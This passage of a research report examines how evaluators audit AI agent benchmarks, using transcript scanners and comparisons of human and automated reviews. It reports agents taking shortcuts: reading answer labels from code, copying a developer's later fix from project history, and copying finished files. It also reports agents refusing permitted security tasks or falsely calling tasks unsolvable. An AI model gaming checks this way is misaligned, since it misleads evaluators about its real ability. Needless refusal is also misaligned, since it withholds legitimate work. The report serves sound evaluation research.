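Luo and colleagues also found that blocking one route to an answer may leave another open, so they test a repair by running new agents and reviewing any new passes. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks, applies a similar check to each new task. Its developers run several leading agents, read the transcripts, and redesign the task if an agent finds an unintended shortcut.

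### Innocent explanations

A quick pass may come from a good method. If a task asks for the number of primes below a million, an agent can call a standard mathematics library and finish in two steps. This shortcut is a fault only if the task was meant to test whether the agent could write the algorithm itself, in which case the instruction should include that requirement.

An odd transcript doesn't show that the result is wrong. *AgentLens* (2026) rated the process behind 1,136 passing coding runs and called 122 of them (10.7%) "Lucky Passes" because the agent reached a correct patch through a weak process. It has a separate category for efficient runs in which the agent takes an unconventional but valid route. In both cases, the patch was correctly accepted.

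A weak agent may also have one strong skill. A small model trained mainly on database queries might pass a query task that a larger general model fails. Skill is the likely explanation if the small model also passes similar tasks with different graders, but if it fails those, the grader is worth checking.

Contamination may also explain a pass. *FORT-Searcher* treats it as a warning sign when an agent names the correct answer before retrieving any evidence, although a well-informed agent might also have worked it out. A remembered answer is still correct, so a stricter grader would not help. A reviewer can instead change the task's data and answer key, as with the renamed function in the pylint task, and run the agent again. An agent that relies on memory will probably repeat the old answer.

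## Whether a model reading transcripts can tell a faulty environment from a failing agent

Many of these checks end with someone reading a transcript to find out why a run passed or failed. A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of words), as the research group Transluce points out, so evaluators often have a language model read it. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, used a model this way to look for cheating in its evaluations.

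A model that reads a transcript also has to judge what caused a failure. Suppose an agent runs a command to resize an image and gets the error "command not found". The task's author may have wrongly assumed that the program was installed. The author may have left it out on purpose, to see whether the agent would install it. Or the agent may have used the wrong name for a program that is installed. The error message is the same in all three cases, but only the first is a fault in the task.

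### Docent and Inspect Scout

Evaluators can use Transluce's program Docent for this work. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a quick way to find corrupted tasks, faulty scaffolds and unexpected behaviour. A user describes what to look for, and Transluce's tools turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into detailed rules that a model can apply to each transcript. Docent can also investigate a whole collection of runs and write a report that cites the runs behind each claim.

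In InterCode, a benchmark of interactive coding tasks, Docent identified missing software packages that the agent had tried to use. *Introducing Docent* reports that adding them raised GPT-4o's score from 68.6% to 78%, which eliminated about 30% of its failures. Rerunning the agent after changing the environment gives stronger evidence that the environment was at fault than an error message does. But if the benchmark's author meant agents to install the packages themselves, adding them made the tasks easier without making them fairer.

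Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout with the UK AI Security Institute. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the program's scanners can look for misconfigured environments and refusals, either by matching text patterns or by asking a language model. The program can also compare a scanner's answers with human labels.

### How bulk scanning works

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a procedure based on current practice at several evaluation organisations. Its example comes from Cybench, a set of 40 security tasks. Agents had scored lower than expected, so the researchers first read some transcripts and found agents that declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught a few of these cases but missed refusals that were worded differently, so the researchers built a scanner.

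1. **Write a rubric.** It defines each possible verdict and gives examples that do and do not qualify. The refusal rubric had four categories, from an honest attempt to a persistent refusal. The scanner may also need facts from outside the transcript, such as the intended solution. The prompt has to make clear that the model is grading a finished attempt, because scanners sometimes start solving the task themselves.
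2. **Test the rubric on labelled transcripts.** The researchers start with a small batch, compare the scanner's verdicts with human labels, and revise the wording. They repeat the test if they switch to another model, which may interpret the same rubric differently.
3. **Scan the full set.** Models can overlook details in the middle of a long text, so it may help to split transcripts into parts. A single message is enough to show that a tool timed out, but a scanner looking for contradictions needs the whole conversation.
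4. **Cite the message that shows the fault.** Inspect Scout numbers the messages, and Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* explains that this lets the model link to the ones it relies on. Scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript, and a citation makes such errors less common and easier to catch.
5. **Check a stratified sample.** Reviewers draw transcripts from every verdict and from both passes and failures. They include unflagged transcripts, because flagged ones cannot reveal what the scanner missed. Ideally, they do not see the scanner's verdicts.

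The refusal scanner did extremely well on 400 transcripts, with an F1 score of 0.998 for whether a refusal had occurred. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Refusals are easy to identify because the evidence is usually in the agent's own words. Whether the environment is at fault also depends on what the task's author intended, which may not be in the transcript.

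This difficulty affected even the refusal rubric. Some agents gave up after claiming that the task was unsolvable or the container was faulty, so Dubois and colleagues changed the rubric to count abandoning a supposedly unsolvable task as an indirect refusal. That makes sense for measuring refusals, but it could hide a broken task, because an agent that correctly reported a fault and stopped would count as refusing.

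### Two early reviews

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each attempted 71 security tasks ten times. Staff first read a sample of failed runs, then measured transcript length, counted tool calls and searched for phrases. They used model scanners only on a small subset and accepted the results without checking them.

Counting the messages in each transcript was enough to reveal the most serious problem. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually entered through the tool for submitting answers. The model used that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These failures reflected neither a broken environment nor a lack of skill. The institute concluded that it could not judge the model's ability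 on tasks the model had never tried.

Another model ended some attempts with long, emotional messages of resignation. In one, it said it could not continue without access to certain program files. The institute's scanner read messages one at a time, so it could not have checked whether the files were missing or the agent had failed to find them. An agent's own explanation is weak evidence either way, since a model may also blame its own code for a fault in the benchmark.

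*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used model scanners more. Its researchers collected 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, and applied a set of Docent rubrics to 1,634 transcripts from CORE-Bench, AssistantBench (web research) and SciCode (scientific programming).

In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one barrier in its environment, such as a crashed browser, an unavailable file or a missing software package. These barriers did not necessarily cause the failures, because an agent can get past a barrier and then fail for another reason. Some barriers may also have been part of the test, because CORE-Bench leaves Python packages uninstalled so that agents have to set up the software themselves. The researchers checked a sample of flagged transcripts by hand to estimate the scanner's precision.

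Two of their other findings are clearer. The official code for τ-bench included a scaffold whose worked examples were real tasks from the benchmark. The team discovered this only after completing the runs and had to discard the results. In AssistantBench, agents were instructed to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader treated it as their answer.

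Some faults may leave nothing for a scanner to find. For example, model providers limit how many requests a customer can send. If an agent exceeds the limit and its software doesn't report the error, the run ends with a wrong answer.

### Four scanners tested against people

Neither review measured how often its scanners missed a fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* did, using four scanners based on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist:

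- **Ground truth access** looks for an answer or solution that the agent should not have been able to see.
- **Tool failure** looks for required tools or services that did not work.
- **Answer format ambiguity** looks for unstated requirements, such as units or the number of decimal places.
- **Guessing** looks for tasks with so few plausible answers that an agent could pass by luck.

Human graders and scanners used the same scale. A grade of 0 means no evidence of a fault, 1 means a possible fault, 2 means a clear fault that does not seem to change the result, and 3 means a clear fault that does. Grades of 2 and 3 counted as flags.

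Five reviewers first graded transcripts used to develop the scanners. The transcripts contained few clear faults, so the researchers created more, for example by making a search tool return server errors and by removing the required output format from instructions. They then finalized the scanners' prompts and tested the scanners on real transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench, CVE-Bench, KernelBench (code for graphics processors) and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. They ran all four scanners with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

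The researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, because faults were rare and a random sample would have contained too few to study. This sample heavily overrepresented flagged transcripts, so they weighted each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represented.

Suppose a scanner flags 30 of a benchmark's 300 transcripts. Reviewers read 25 of the flagged transcripts and find ten real faults, then read 25 of the unflagged ones and find one. Each flagged transcript in the sample represents 1.2 transcripts, and each unflagged one represents 10.8. The scanner therefore caught an estimated 12 faults and missed 10.8, for a recall of 53%. Without the weights, it would seem to have caught 10 of 11 faults, or 91%.

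The weighted results for the real test were:

| Scanner | Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Guessing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Ground truth access | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Ground truth access | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Answer format ambiguity | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
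| Answer format ambiguity | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The scanner for guessable answers performed best and the one for broken tools performed worst. Combining the two models' flags, either by requiring both to agree or by accepting a flag from either, improved the best F1 for only one scanner, the one for answer format ambiguity, from 0.37 to 0.40.

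### Why only one tool-failure flag in six was right

The F1 formula can be rearranged to give the precision of GPT-5.4's tool-failure scanner:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.27 × 0.74 / (1.48 − 0.27) ≈ 0.17

This agrees, apart from rounding, with the 0.16 in the table. A reviewer would find about one real fault in every six flags.

That seems much worse than the guessing scanner, but the two made mistakes on sound transcripts at similar rates. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 11% of transcripts without a tool failure and 14% of those without a guessing problem. The published figures imply that about 2.8% of transcripts had a real tool failure, while about 20% had a guessable answer. In 1,000 transcripts, this works out as follows:

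| | Guessing | Tool failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real faults | 200 | 28 |
| Real faults flagged | 186 | 21 |
| Sound transcripts flagged | 112 | 107 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 16% |

The number of false alarms is almost the same, but the tool-failure scanner had far fewer real faults to find. Its flags are still useful for triage, since a flagged transcript is about six times as likely as a random one to contain a tool failure. Claude's version was much less useful. It caught 17% of the real failures and wrongly flagged 8% of the other transcripts, a difference that could easily be chance because the sample had only ten confirmed failures.

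Many of the false alarms came from ordinary errors. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents working on SciCode and CORE-Bench had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. A scanner therefore has to pick out the few errors that the task's author did not intend and the agent did not cause.

CORE-Bench's missing packages made it especially hard to tell a faulty environment from a failing agent. Claude correctly treated trouble installing software as part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported it as a tool failure. The scanner's prompt included two rules to prevent this mistake: a command line that returns "command not found" is working properly, and software the agent can install does not count as a tool.

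That rule would also exclude missing programs that the author had meant to provide, such as the packages missing from InterCode. The researchers' general definition of tool failure includes missing dependencies, but their final prompt largely leaves them out. The scanner's recall of 0.74 is therefore poor evidence of how well it would find missing software.

The other scanners also made mistakes about a benchmark's purpose. They flagged nearly every CVE-Bench transcript as a possible leak, although agents in that benchmark are supposed to break into websites and find hidden information. In a customer service conversation from τ²-bench, one speaker told the other which order contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 treated the order number as a leaked answer and gave the transcript a 3, while Claude and the human grader both gave it a 0.

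A sentence about the benchmark's purpose might prevent some of these errors. Grouping the flags would also save time. If 40 transcripts show the same program missing, a reviewer can settle all 40 flags by asking once whether the author meant to include it. Dubois and colleagues provide a simple pattern scanner that lists every missing command and the message where it appears.

### Faults that people confirmed

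Despite the false alarms, the scanners helped reviewers find real problems, including some they would probably have missed by reading transcripts at random.

In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final graph. It found the labels in the third program's code and submitted them without running anything. Other CORE-Bench answers were easy to guess because they were common colours or typical statistical results, such as a p-value below 0.05. The grader also rejected reasonable variations, such as "light blue" where the answer key had "blue".

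Scanners found a more direct leak in SWE-bench Verified. An agent working on a Django task searched the project's history, found the developers' later fix, and copied it, including the comments. Some other tasks included the complete solution in the issue text.

Human reviewers did not always agree with the scanners about how serious a problem was. CVE-Bench tells agents to send a stolen file in the format `{'file_path': 'file_content'}`. One agent first used the literal string "file_path" as the key, then tried the file's actual location, and eventually passed. GPT-5.4 graded the ambiguity as a clear fault, while the human reviewer graded it as only a possible one.

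The scanners also found genuine environment problems in CORE-Bench, including commands that timed out and outside services that failed. These were hard to tell apart from the many installation errors that the benchmark was designed to produce.

### Graders who had seen the scanners' answers

The human graders could see the scanners' output when they graded the test transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend against this because a plausible explanation can influence a reviewer. If a scanner wrongly describes a time-out as a broken tool, a grader may accept the description and mark the flag as correct. A grader may also read an unflagged transcript less carefully. Both effects would make the scanners look more accurate than they are.

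The explanations could also have made the human grades more accurate by pointing to evidence that a tired reader would miss, so their net effect is uncertain.

The development results allow a rough check of whether seeing scanner output led reviewers to grade in ways that inflated the test scores, because reviewers graded the development transcripts without it. For ground truth access, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.51 in development and Claude had 0.49, and both scored 0.50 on the test. For tool failure, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.18 in development to 0.27 on the test, and Claude rose from 0.13 to 0.14. These results show no sign of large, general inflation. But the researchers had adjusted their prompts to suit the development transcripts, which would have raised the development scores, and the two sets covered different benchmarks. Having a second group grade the test transcripts without seeing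 scanner output would be a better check.

### How many clean transcripts are enough

Evaluators also need to know what they can conclude when a scan finds nothing. The calculation is the one for an agent that fails every run, adjusted for faults that the reader misses. If a share f of transcripts contains a fault and a reader notices a share r of those faults, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is:

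(1 − f × r)ⁿ

Clean transcripts rule out a fault rate of 5% with 95% confidence if the chance of finding no faults at that rate is no more than 5%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* assumes that people notice 80% of faults and scanners notice 50%, so it recommends about 75 clean transcripts graded by people or 120 graded by a scanner.

Recall was too low for some of the scanners in the same study. It was below 50% for five of the eight combinations of scanner and model.

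| Reader | Recall | Clean transcripts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect reader | 100% | 59 |
| Person, as assumed | 80% | 74 |
| Scanner, as assumed | 50% | 119 |
| GPT-5.4, answer format ambiguity | 25% | 239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, tool failure | 17% | 351 |

A transcript counts as clean if a person has checked and rejected its flag. With GPT-5.4's tool-failure scanner, reviewers should expect to reject about 13 flags in 120 sound transcripts.

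The calculation also assumes independent transcripts, so it is safer to take each one from a different task.

Finding no faults in a sample of transcripts doesn't show that a benchmark has none. If 2% of transcripts contained a fault, human reviewers who catch 80% of faults would still find none in a sample of 75 transcripts about 30% of the time.

About 200 transcripts are enough to estimate a fault rate below 10% to within five percentage points. Evaluators need about 100 confirmed faults to estimate a scanner's recall reasonably well. If one in ten transcripts is faulty, that could mean reading 1,000 of them. The tool-failure test had only ten confirmed faults, so GPT-5.4's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

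### Whether failed runs attract extra flags

A transcript often reveals whether the agent passed, which could also bias the auditor. When a run fails, the auditor might treat the task as broken and search for a fault that explains the failure. Its findings would then partly repeat the scores it was supposed to check.

ABA flagged more tasks for major issues when it could read transcripts, so Wang and colleagues tested whether it was flagging tasks just because the agent had failed them. They sorted tasks into four groups by whether the agent had passed and whether ABA had flagged the task, and compared the results with and without transcripts. If failure alone explained the extra flags, they would all be on failed tasks. But on most of the benchmarks, the share of tasks that were both passed and flagged stayed about the same or rose when ABA had transcripts.

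This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but an agent's failure could still have influenced the auditor. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks. Without transcripts, the auditor flags five passed tasks and five failed ones. With transcripts, it flags six passed tasks and 14 failed ones. Flags on passed tasks have increased, but nine of the ten extra flags are on failed tasks. That could mean that the auditor is biased towards flagging failures, or that broken tasks cause more failures.

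Flags on passed tasks can also be wrong. ABA describes a major issue as one that makes a task unsolvable, so if an agent passes a task flagged with one, the fault is probably less serious than the flag indicates, unless the agent passed from memory, by guessing, or because the grader was lenient.

A more direct test would give the auditor the same transcript twice, once labeled as a pass and once as a fail, with any other mention of the result removed. Any consistent difference in the findings would then come from the label.

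## How far automated and human audits agree

Evaluators can also test an automated auditor by having people review the same tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI published such a comparison for the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

### Two reviews of the same 286 tasks

The audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks (39%) as possibly broken. Two reviews of those tasks then ran in parallel, one by investigator agents supervised by a researcher and one by a group of software engineers.

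The agents investigated each task several times before the researcher made the final judgement. Five engineers reviewed each task after training on the benchmark's goals and on borderline cases. They chose labels for the faults they saw, rated how severe each fault was, and passed disagreements on for further review.

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
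| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Main fault is tests that check too little | 4.1% of all tasks (about 30) | 9.4% of all tasks (about 69) |

OpenAI's published estimate, that about 30% of the tasks are broken, lies between the two results.

Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project. The instruction asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instruction fails.

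The agents and the engineers differed most on tests that check too little. This may be because the agents studied how models had failed, and a lax test produces passes instead of failures. The engineers also tended to give a task several labels, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the agents undercounted overlapping faults.

### What the 74% measures

OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. This figure concerns the categories of fault the agents had assigned, such as "overly strict tests", not whether a task was broken. The Decoder presents it more broadly, as the rate at which the two sides agreed.

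A 74% overlap is also easier to reach when reviewers can choose several labels. If an engineer picked two of the four main categories at random, the pair would include the agents' category half the time.

Judging by the totals alone, the agents and engineers could have agreed on whether a task was broken for anywhere from 57% to 83% of the 286 tasks. Agreement is highest, at 237 tasks (kappa 0.51), if the engineers upheld all 200 of the agents' findings and added 49. It is lowest, and worse than chance (kappa −0.22), if both reviews found the same 163 tasks broken and disagreed on the rest.

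A researcher made the final decision in the agents' review, and the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, so even an exact agreement rate would not compare software alone with people alone. OpenAI does not report how often the researcher overruled the agents or how often the engineers changed their minds. Publishing the agents' raw verdicts and the engineers' first judgements would allow a cleaner comparison.

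### How 249 fits with "not broken"

OpenAI also writes that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. That seems to conflict with the engineers' total of 249 broken tasks, which leaves out 37 of the 286 flagged tasks.

The explanation may be that OpenAI uses "flagged" in two senses. It says that the filter flagged 286 tasks and that its analysis pipeline flagged 200 as broken. If the sentence refers to the 200, the engineers probably judged all of them broken, along with 49 of the 86 tasks that the agents had cleared. The agreement rate would be the 83% above.

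If the sentence refers to all 286, the engineers' total must depend on more than the most common label. Suppose three engineers call a task's tests too strict but rate the fault as minor, and two call the task sound. The most common label is a fault, but OpenAI might not count the task as broken. Further review could also have overturned some of the labels. OpenAI does not explain how it turned five sets of labels into one verdict, so either reading is possible.

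Under the first reading, the engineers overturned none of the agents' findings, which would be encouraging for automated triage. But the agents would also have cleared 49 tasks that the engineers considered broken.

### The 445 tasks outside the review

Both whole-benchmark percentages are calculated as if the 445 unflagged tasks were sound. OpenAI does not report that anyone reviewed those tasks, so its audit measures the filter's precision but not its recall. If the engineers' verdicts are right, at least 34.1% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

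A random sample would fill this gap. Suppose engineers review 60 of the 445 tasks and find nothing wrong. By the same formula as for an agent that fails every run, up to 4.9% of the 445 tasks, or about 22, could still plausibly be broken. The filter would then have caught at least 249 of 271 broken tasks, a recall of 92%. Other results would lead to quite different conclusions:

| Broken tasks in the sample of 60 | Broken tasks missed among the 445 | Recall of the filter |
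| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At most 22 | At least 92% |
| 3 | About 22 (5 to 62) | 92% (80% to 98%) |
| 9 | About 67 (32 to 118) | 79% (68% to 89%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals and assume that the engineers notice every fault. If the engineers noticed only 80% of faults, a clean sample would still allow for about 27 missed tasks.

It would help to mix the 60 tasks with flagged ones without telling the engineers which are which. People who know that every task has been flagged may look harder for faults and be readier to call a small one serious. One engineer would need roughly 120 hours to review the 60 tasks at about two hours each, the rate in the review by Dan and colleagues.

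### What another team found in unflagged tasks

Dan and colleagues reviewed the same 731 tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2, and their results give some idea of what flags can miss. Their two main audits also flagged 200 tasks, but the matching total is a coincidence, and the two lists may differ considerably.

Engineers upheld a flag on at least 142 of the 200 tasks and rejected the flags on 45, so precision was between 71% and 78%. A final review of the whole set led to edits to 340 more tasks, at most 17 of which were among the 200.

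Most of the 340 edits do not show that a task was broken. In 223 tasks, only the grading files changed, often to run only the relevant tests instead of all of a project's tests. Such a change can prevent crashes, but the old files may have graded correctly most of the time. Another 15 edits reworded instructions or added detail without fixing any defect.

The more informative edits are the 94 that added a missing requirement and the two that corrected a contradiction between the instruction and the tests. At least 79 of these 96 tasks were unflagged, or 15% of all 531 unflagged tasks. If the same share of the 445 tasks that OpenAI's filter left unflagged were faulty, the filter would have missed about 66.

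We can also estimate recall for missing requirements alone. The final set of repairs and removals includes 141 tasks with this fault, and the flags led directly to 47 of them, or 33%. Counting every task flagged for any reason could raise this to 45% at most. Many of the later additions were short, such as an exact value or the order of a list, so a reviewer might not have called all of those tasks broken. But even a short omission can cause a correct solution to fail if a hidden test requires the unstated value.

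### Similar totals, different questions

Several other audits have covered the same 731 tasks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of how well models write tests, uses a model to score each task's official tests from 0 to 100. The score is lower if the tests are weak, depend on one implementation or have little to do with the issue. After a manual check, 461 tasks met the threshold of 80 and 270 did not.

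| Audit | What it counted | Tasks | Share of 731 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dan and colleagues, earlier automated audit | Wrong difficulty, tests that do not match the instruction, or ways to cheat | 387 | 53% |
| OpenAI, filter | Any likely fault | 286 | 39% |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Tests that score below 80 | 270 | 37% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that demand unstated details | 258 | 35% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 249 | 34% |
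| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 200 | 27% |
| Dan and colleagues, two main audits | Defects left after earlier revisions | 200 | 27% |
| ABA, static mode | Major issues | 85 | 12% |

Five of these totals are between 27% and 37%, but similar totals don't show that the audits agree, because the audits looked for different things and may have flagged different tasks. Two lists of 249 and 258 tasks would share about 88 by chance, and could share anything from none to 249. Only comparing the lists would show how far the audits agree.

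Some audits count wrong verdicts on runs rather than broken tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports on an audit of SWE-Bench Pro by Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve found that the graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the runs it reviewed. This is close to OpenAI's 30%, but OpenAI's figure counts broken tasks, which can still produce correct verdicts. For example, a test that requires an unstated function name can wrongly fail a good solution, but its verdict is still correct when it fails a bad one.

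An independent reviewer had Claude examine 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. In one task, users of a discussion forum should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks this case. Another task's tests were written before the project's developers noticed a bug, so they require the buggy behaviour and fail an agent that follows the instruction correctly.

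The sample was random, so it could include tasks that every model passed, which may be why lenient tests made up a larger part of the total than in the other audits. OpenAI's engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in about 69 of their 249 broken tasks, and Dan and colleagues recorded 34 tasks with insufficient tests against 141 with unstated requirements. The audits therefore differ on which kind of fault is most common and on how many tasks are broken.

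### Agreement before and after reading the model's report

A study of ELT-Bench shows how much reviewers' judgments depend on what they see first. The benchmark has 100 tasks in which an agent copies data from several sources into one database and computes new tables from it. The grader compares each column of the new tables with an answer key. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 failed tasks, which contained 660 rejected columns.

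Claude Opus 4.5 investigated every rejected column. It compared the agent's values with the expected ones, then tried to write a database query that reproduced the answer key exactly. It succeeded for 630 columns. For the other 30, it concluded that no reasonable reading of the task led to the expected values.

A data engineer read all the reports and found no main diagnosis that needed correcting. The engineer then attributed 442 column failures (67%) to the agent and 218 (33%) to the benchmark. The benchmark caused at least one of these failures in 67 of the 81 tasks.

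To check this sorting, three people classified 50 of the columns using the model's reports. They agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, with a kappa of 0.85. People usually drew the same conclusion from the same report, but the report could still be wrong, since a persuasive but mistaken explanation would also produce agreement.

Zanoli and colleagues ran a stricter test on the 30 columns with suspect answers. Three data engineers wrote their own queries from the task and the source data, without seeing the model's analysis or the answer key. Their results matched the model's proposed values only 36.7% of the time on average.

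The 30 columns were unusually difficult, and the engineers had to produce exact values instead of choosing a category, so the drop from 94.7% to 36.7% does not measure the influence of the reports. The engineers matched one another only 57.8% of the time. Their disagreement is evidence that the model was right to flag these columns, but not that its repairs were correct. Zanoli and colleagues removed the columns instead of using the proposed values.

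### A small check of the remaining failures

Zanoli and colleagues also changed the grader to accept equivalent answers. In one task, for example, the agent had given a country's growth rate as 0.0441, while the answer key gave it as 4.41, in per cent. The new grader accepted 156 of the rejected columns. This change and the removal of the 30 suspect columns together raised the number of correct tables from 46 to 66 out of 203.

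Three engineers then judged a sample of 50 columns without knowing what either grader had decided. They approved all 20 of the newly accepted columns in the sample, but also at least 7 of the 15 that both graders had rejected.

This second result matters more for recall. The 15 columns came from a group of 474 in which the audit had mostly blamed the agent. If 7 in 15 columns across the whole group were acceptable, the benchmark would still be rejecting about 220 correct columns. The sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 350, and the engineers did not always agree. The published figures for this group also conflict, since Zanoli and colleagues write both that the engineers accepted seven of the columns and that the engineers disagreed with the graders on all 15.

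The data engineer who read all of the reports had been satisfied with them, but a blind check of 15 columns suggested that many faults remained. OpenAI's audit lacks this kind of check.

All 660 columns the model investigated had failed, so it could not find wrong columns that the grader had accepted. The engineers approved all 15 accepted columns in their sample, but with so few columns, an error rate of up to 18% among accepted columns is still plausible.

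### One person and one model

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 audit in *every benchmark is broken* needed much less work. One reviewer gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instruction, files, reference solution and tests for each of the 89 tasks and asked it to rate the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. The model gave 15 tasks a 2 or 3, and the reviewer then read those tasks.

The reviewer confirmed 10 of the 15 flags, rejected two, and did not have the expertise to judge the other three, so precision was between 67% and 87%.

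In fix-git, the task with the lowest rating, the agent must find lost changes to a website in the project's history and merge them back. Another folder contains finished copies of the files, and the tests check only the files' contents, so an agent can pass by copying them. In another task, the reference solution accepts internet addresses that the instruction rules out, and the tests don't include any such address. One of the two wrong flags was raised because the tests required only 90% accuracy, which is the threshold set in the instruction.

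One person produced these results in a short time, so the approach is realistic for small teams. The results provide little evidence about recall, because the reviewer did not systematically check the high-rated tasks. The 15 flags also can't be compared directly with the 28 tasks that maintainers later repaired, because the model rated only test coverage, while more than half of the repaired tasks had instructions that did not match their tests.

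### Using agents' failed work as a check

Aggarwal and Hu tested their flags by running code instead of asking more reviewers. If a test rejects correct work because of an unstated requirement, some of the solutions that failed it should pass without that requirement.

Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests for 108 flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified, without seeing any agent's patch. The original code still had to fail the new tests, and the reference solution had to pass them. For each task, leading agents had submitted patches that failed only the tests for the new behaviour and broke nothing else. Of 2,186 such patches, 61% passed the looser tests.

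Loosening tests lets more patches pass even if the original tests were fair, so Aggarwal and Hu ran the same procedure on 79 unflagged tasks. When they forced the model to loosen those tests, 29% of the failed patches passed. Given the option to decline, the model loosened none of them. It also declined to loosen the tests for 15 of the 108 flagged tasks, on the grounds that those tests matched the instruction.

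The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flagged tasks have stricter tests. It doesn't prove that every newly passing patch was correct, because a loosened test may no longer check something the instruction requires. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two that flagged the tasks, and it could read both models' reasons. When it worked without those reasons, 49% of the patches on flagged tasks passed.

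### Comparing the results

Researchers have also compared two further systems with human judgements.

 

SPICE is a program that imitates the ratings people gave when OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu report that, on 110 tasks, it matched the raters' majority verdict 87.3% of the time on whether the issue was clear, but only 68.5% of the time on whether the tests were adequate.

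In *AgentSuite*, Suh, Ji and colleagues (2026) present COBA, which combines fixed rules with a language model to look for mismatches between a task's request, tools, expected answer and scoring. They write that it "closely matches" expert reviewers across widely used agent benchmarks. Their summary gives no figures for this match, so it is unclear whether COBA found the same defects as the reviewers or only flagged the same tasks.

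The table sets these results beside those from earlier sections. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Reference standard | What counts as a match | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, filter on SWE-Bench Pro | Five engineers per flagged task | Task is broken for any reason | Unknown | 87% |
| Dan and colleagues, two main audits | Engineers' review of flags, then a review of the whole set | Flag holds at least in part | 33% to 45%, missing requirements only | 71% to 78% |
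| Aggarwal and Hu | Earlier human audits and agents' results | Any flag for tests that demand unstated details | 89% overall, 78% on SWE-Bench Pro | Varies; 4% of sound tasks flagged |
| Tu and colleagues, BenchGuard on BIXBench | 24 issues from expert revisions | Same root cause | 54% for the best model, 83% for five | – |
| Wang and colleagues, ABA | 21 defects from maintainers' repairs; human checks of samples for precision | Same root cause for recall | 67% | 73% without transcripts, 92% with them |
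| Buchanan and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28 repaired tasks | Any flag on a repaired task | 71% | 57% |
| *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, GPT-5.4 | Defects that benchmark authors corrected | Same root cause | 35% to 60% | – |
| *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* | People who could see the scanners' output | Clear fault of the same type in the same transcript | 17% to 93% | 12% to 69% |
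| Zanoli and colleagues | Engineers, partly without the model's reports | Same cause, or same values | Unknown | – |
| *every benchmark is broken* | One person's reading of 15 flagged tasks | Tests check too little | Unknown | 67% to 87% |
| SPICE | Majority of human ratings on 110 tasks | Same rating | – | – |
| Suh and colleagues, COBA | Expert reviewers | – | – | – |

Averaging the recall or precision columns would be a mistake because the studies count different things, including tasks, separate defects and transcripts. Some also accept any flag on the right task, while others require the same root cause.

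The reference standards differ in quality too. Experts who revised BIXBench added an instruction to report one result as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the model judge already accepted both. Tu and colleagues consider this arguably unnecessary, but an auditor's recall still falls if it does not ask for the change.

Agreement looks better when it is measured on clear cases. Aggarwal and Hu's two models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82 on the tasks chosen for validation, but at about 0.6 on the full benchmarks, which include borderline tasks.

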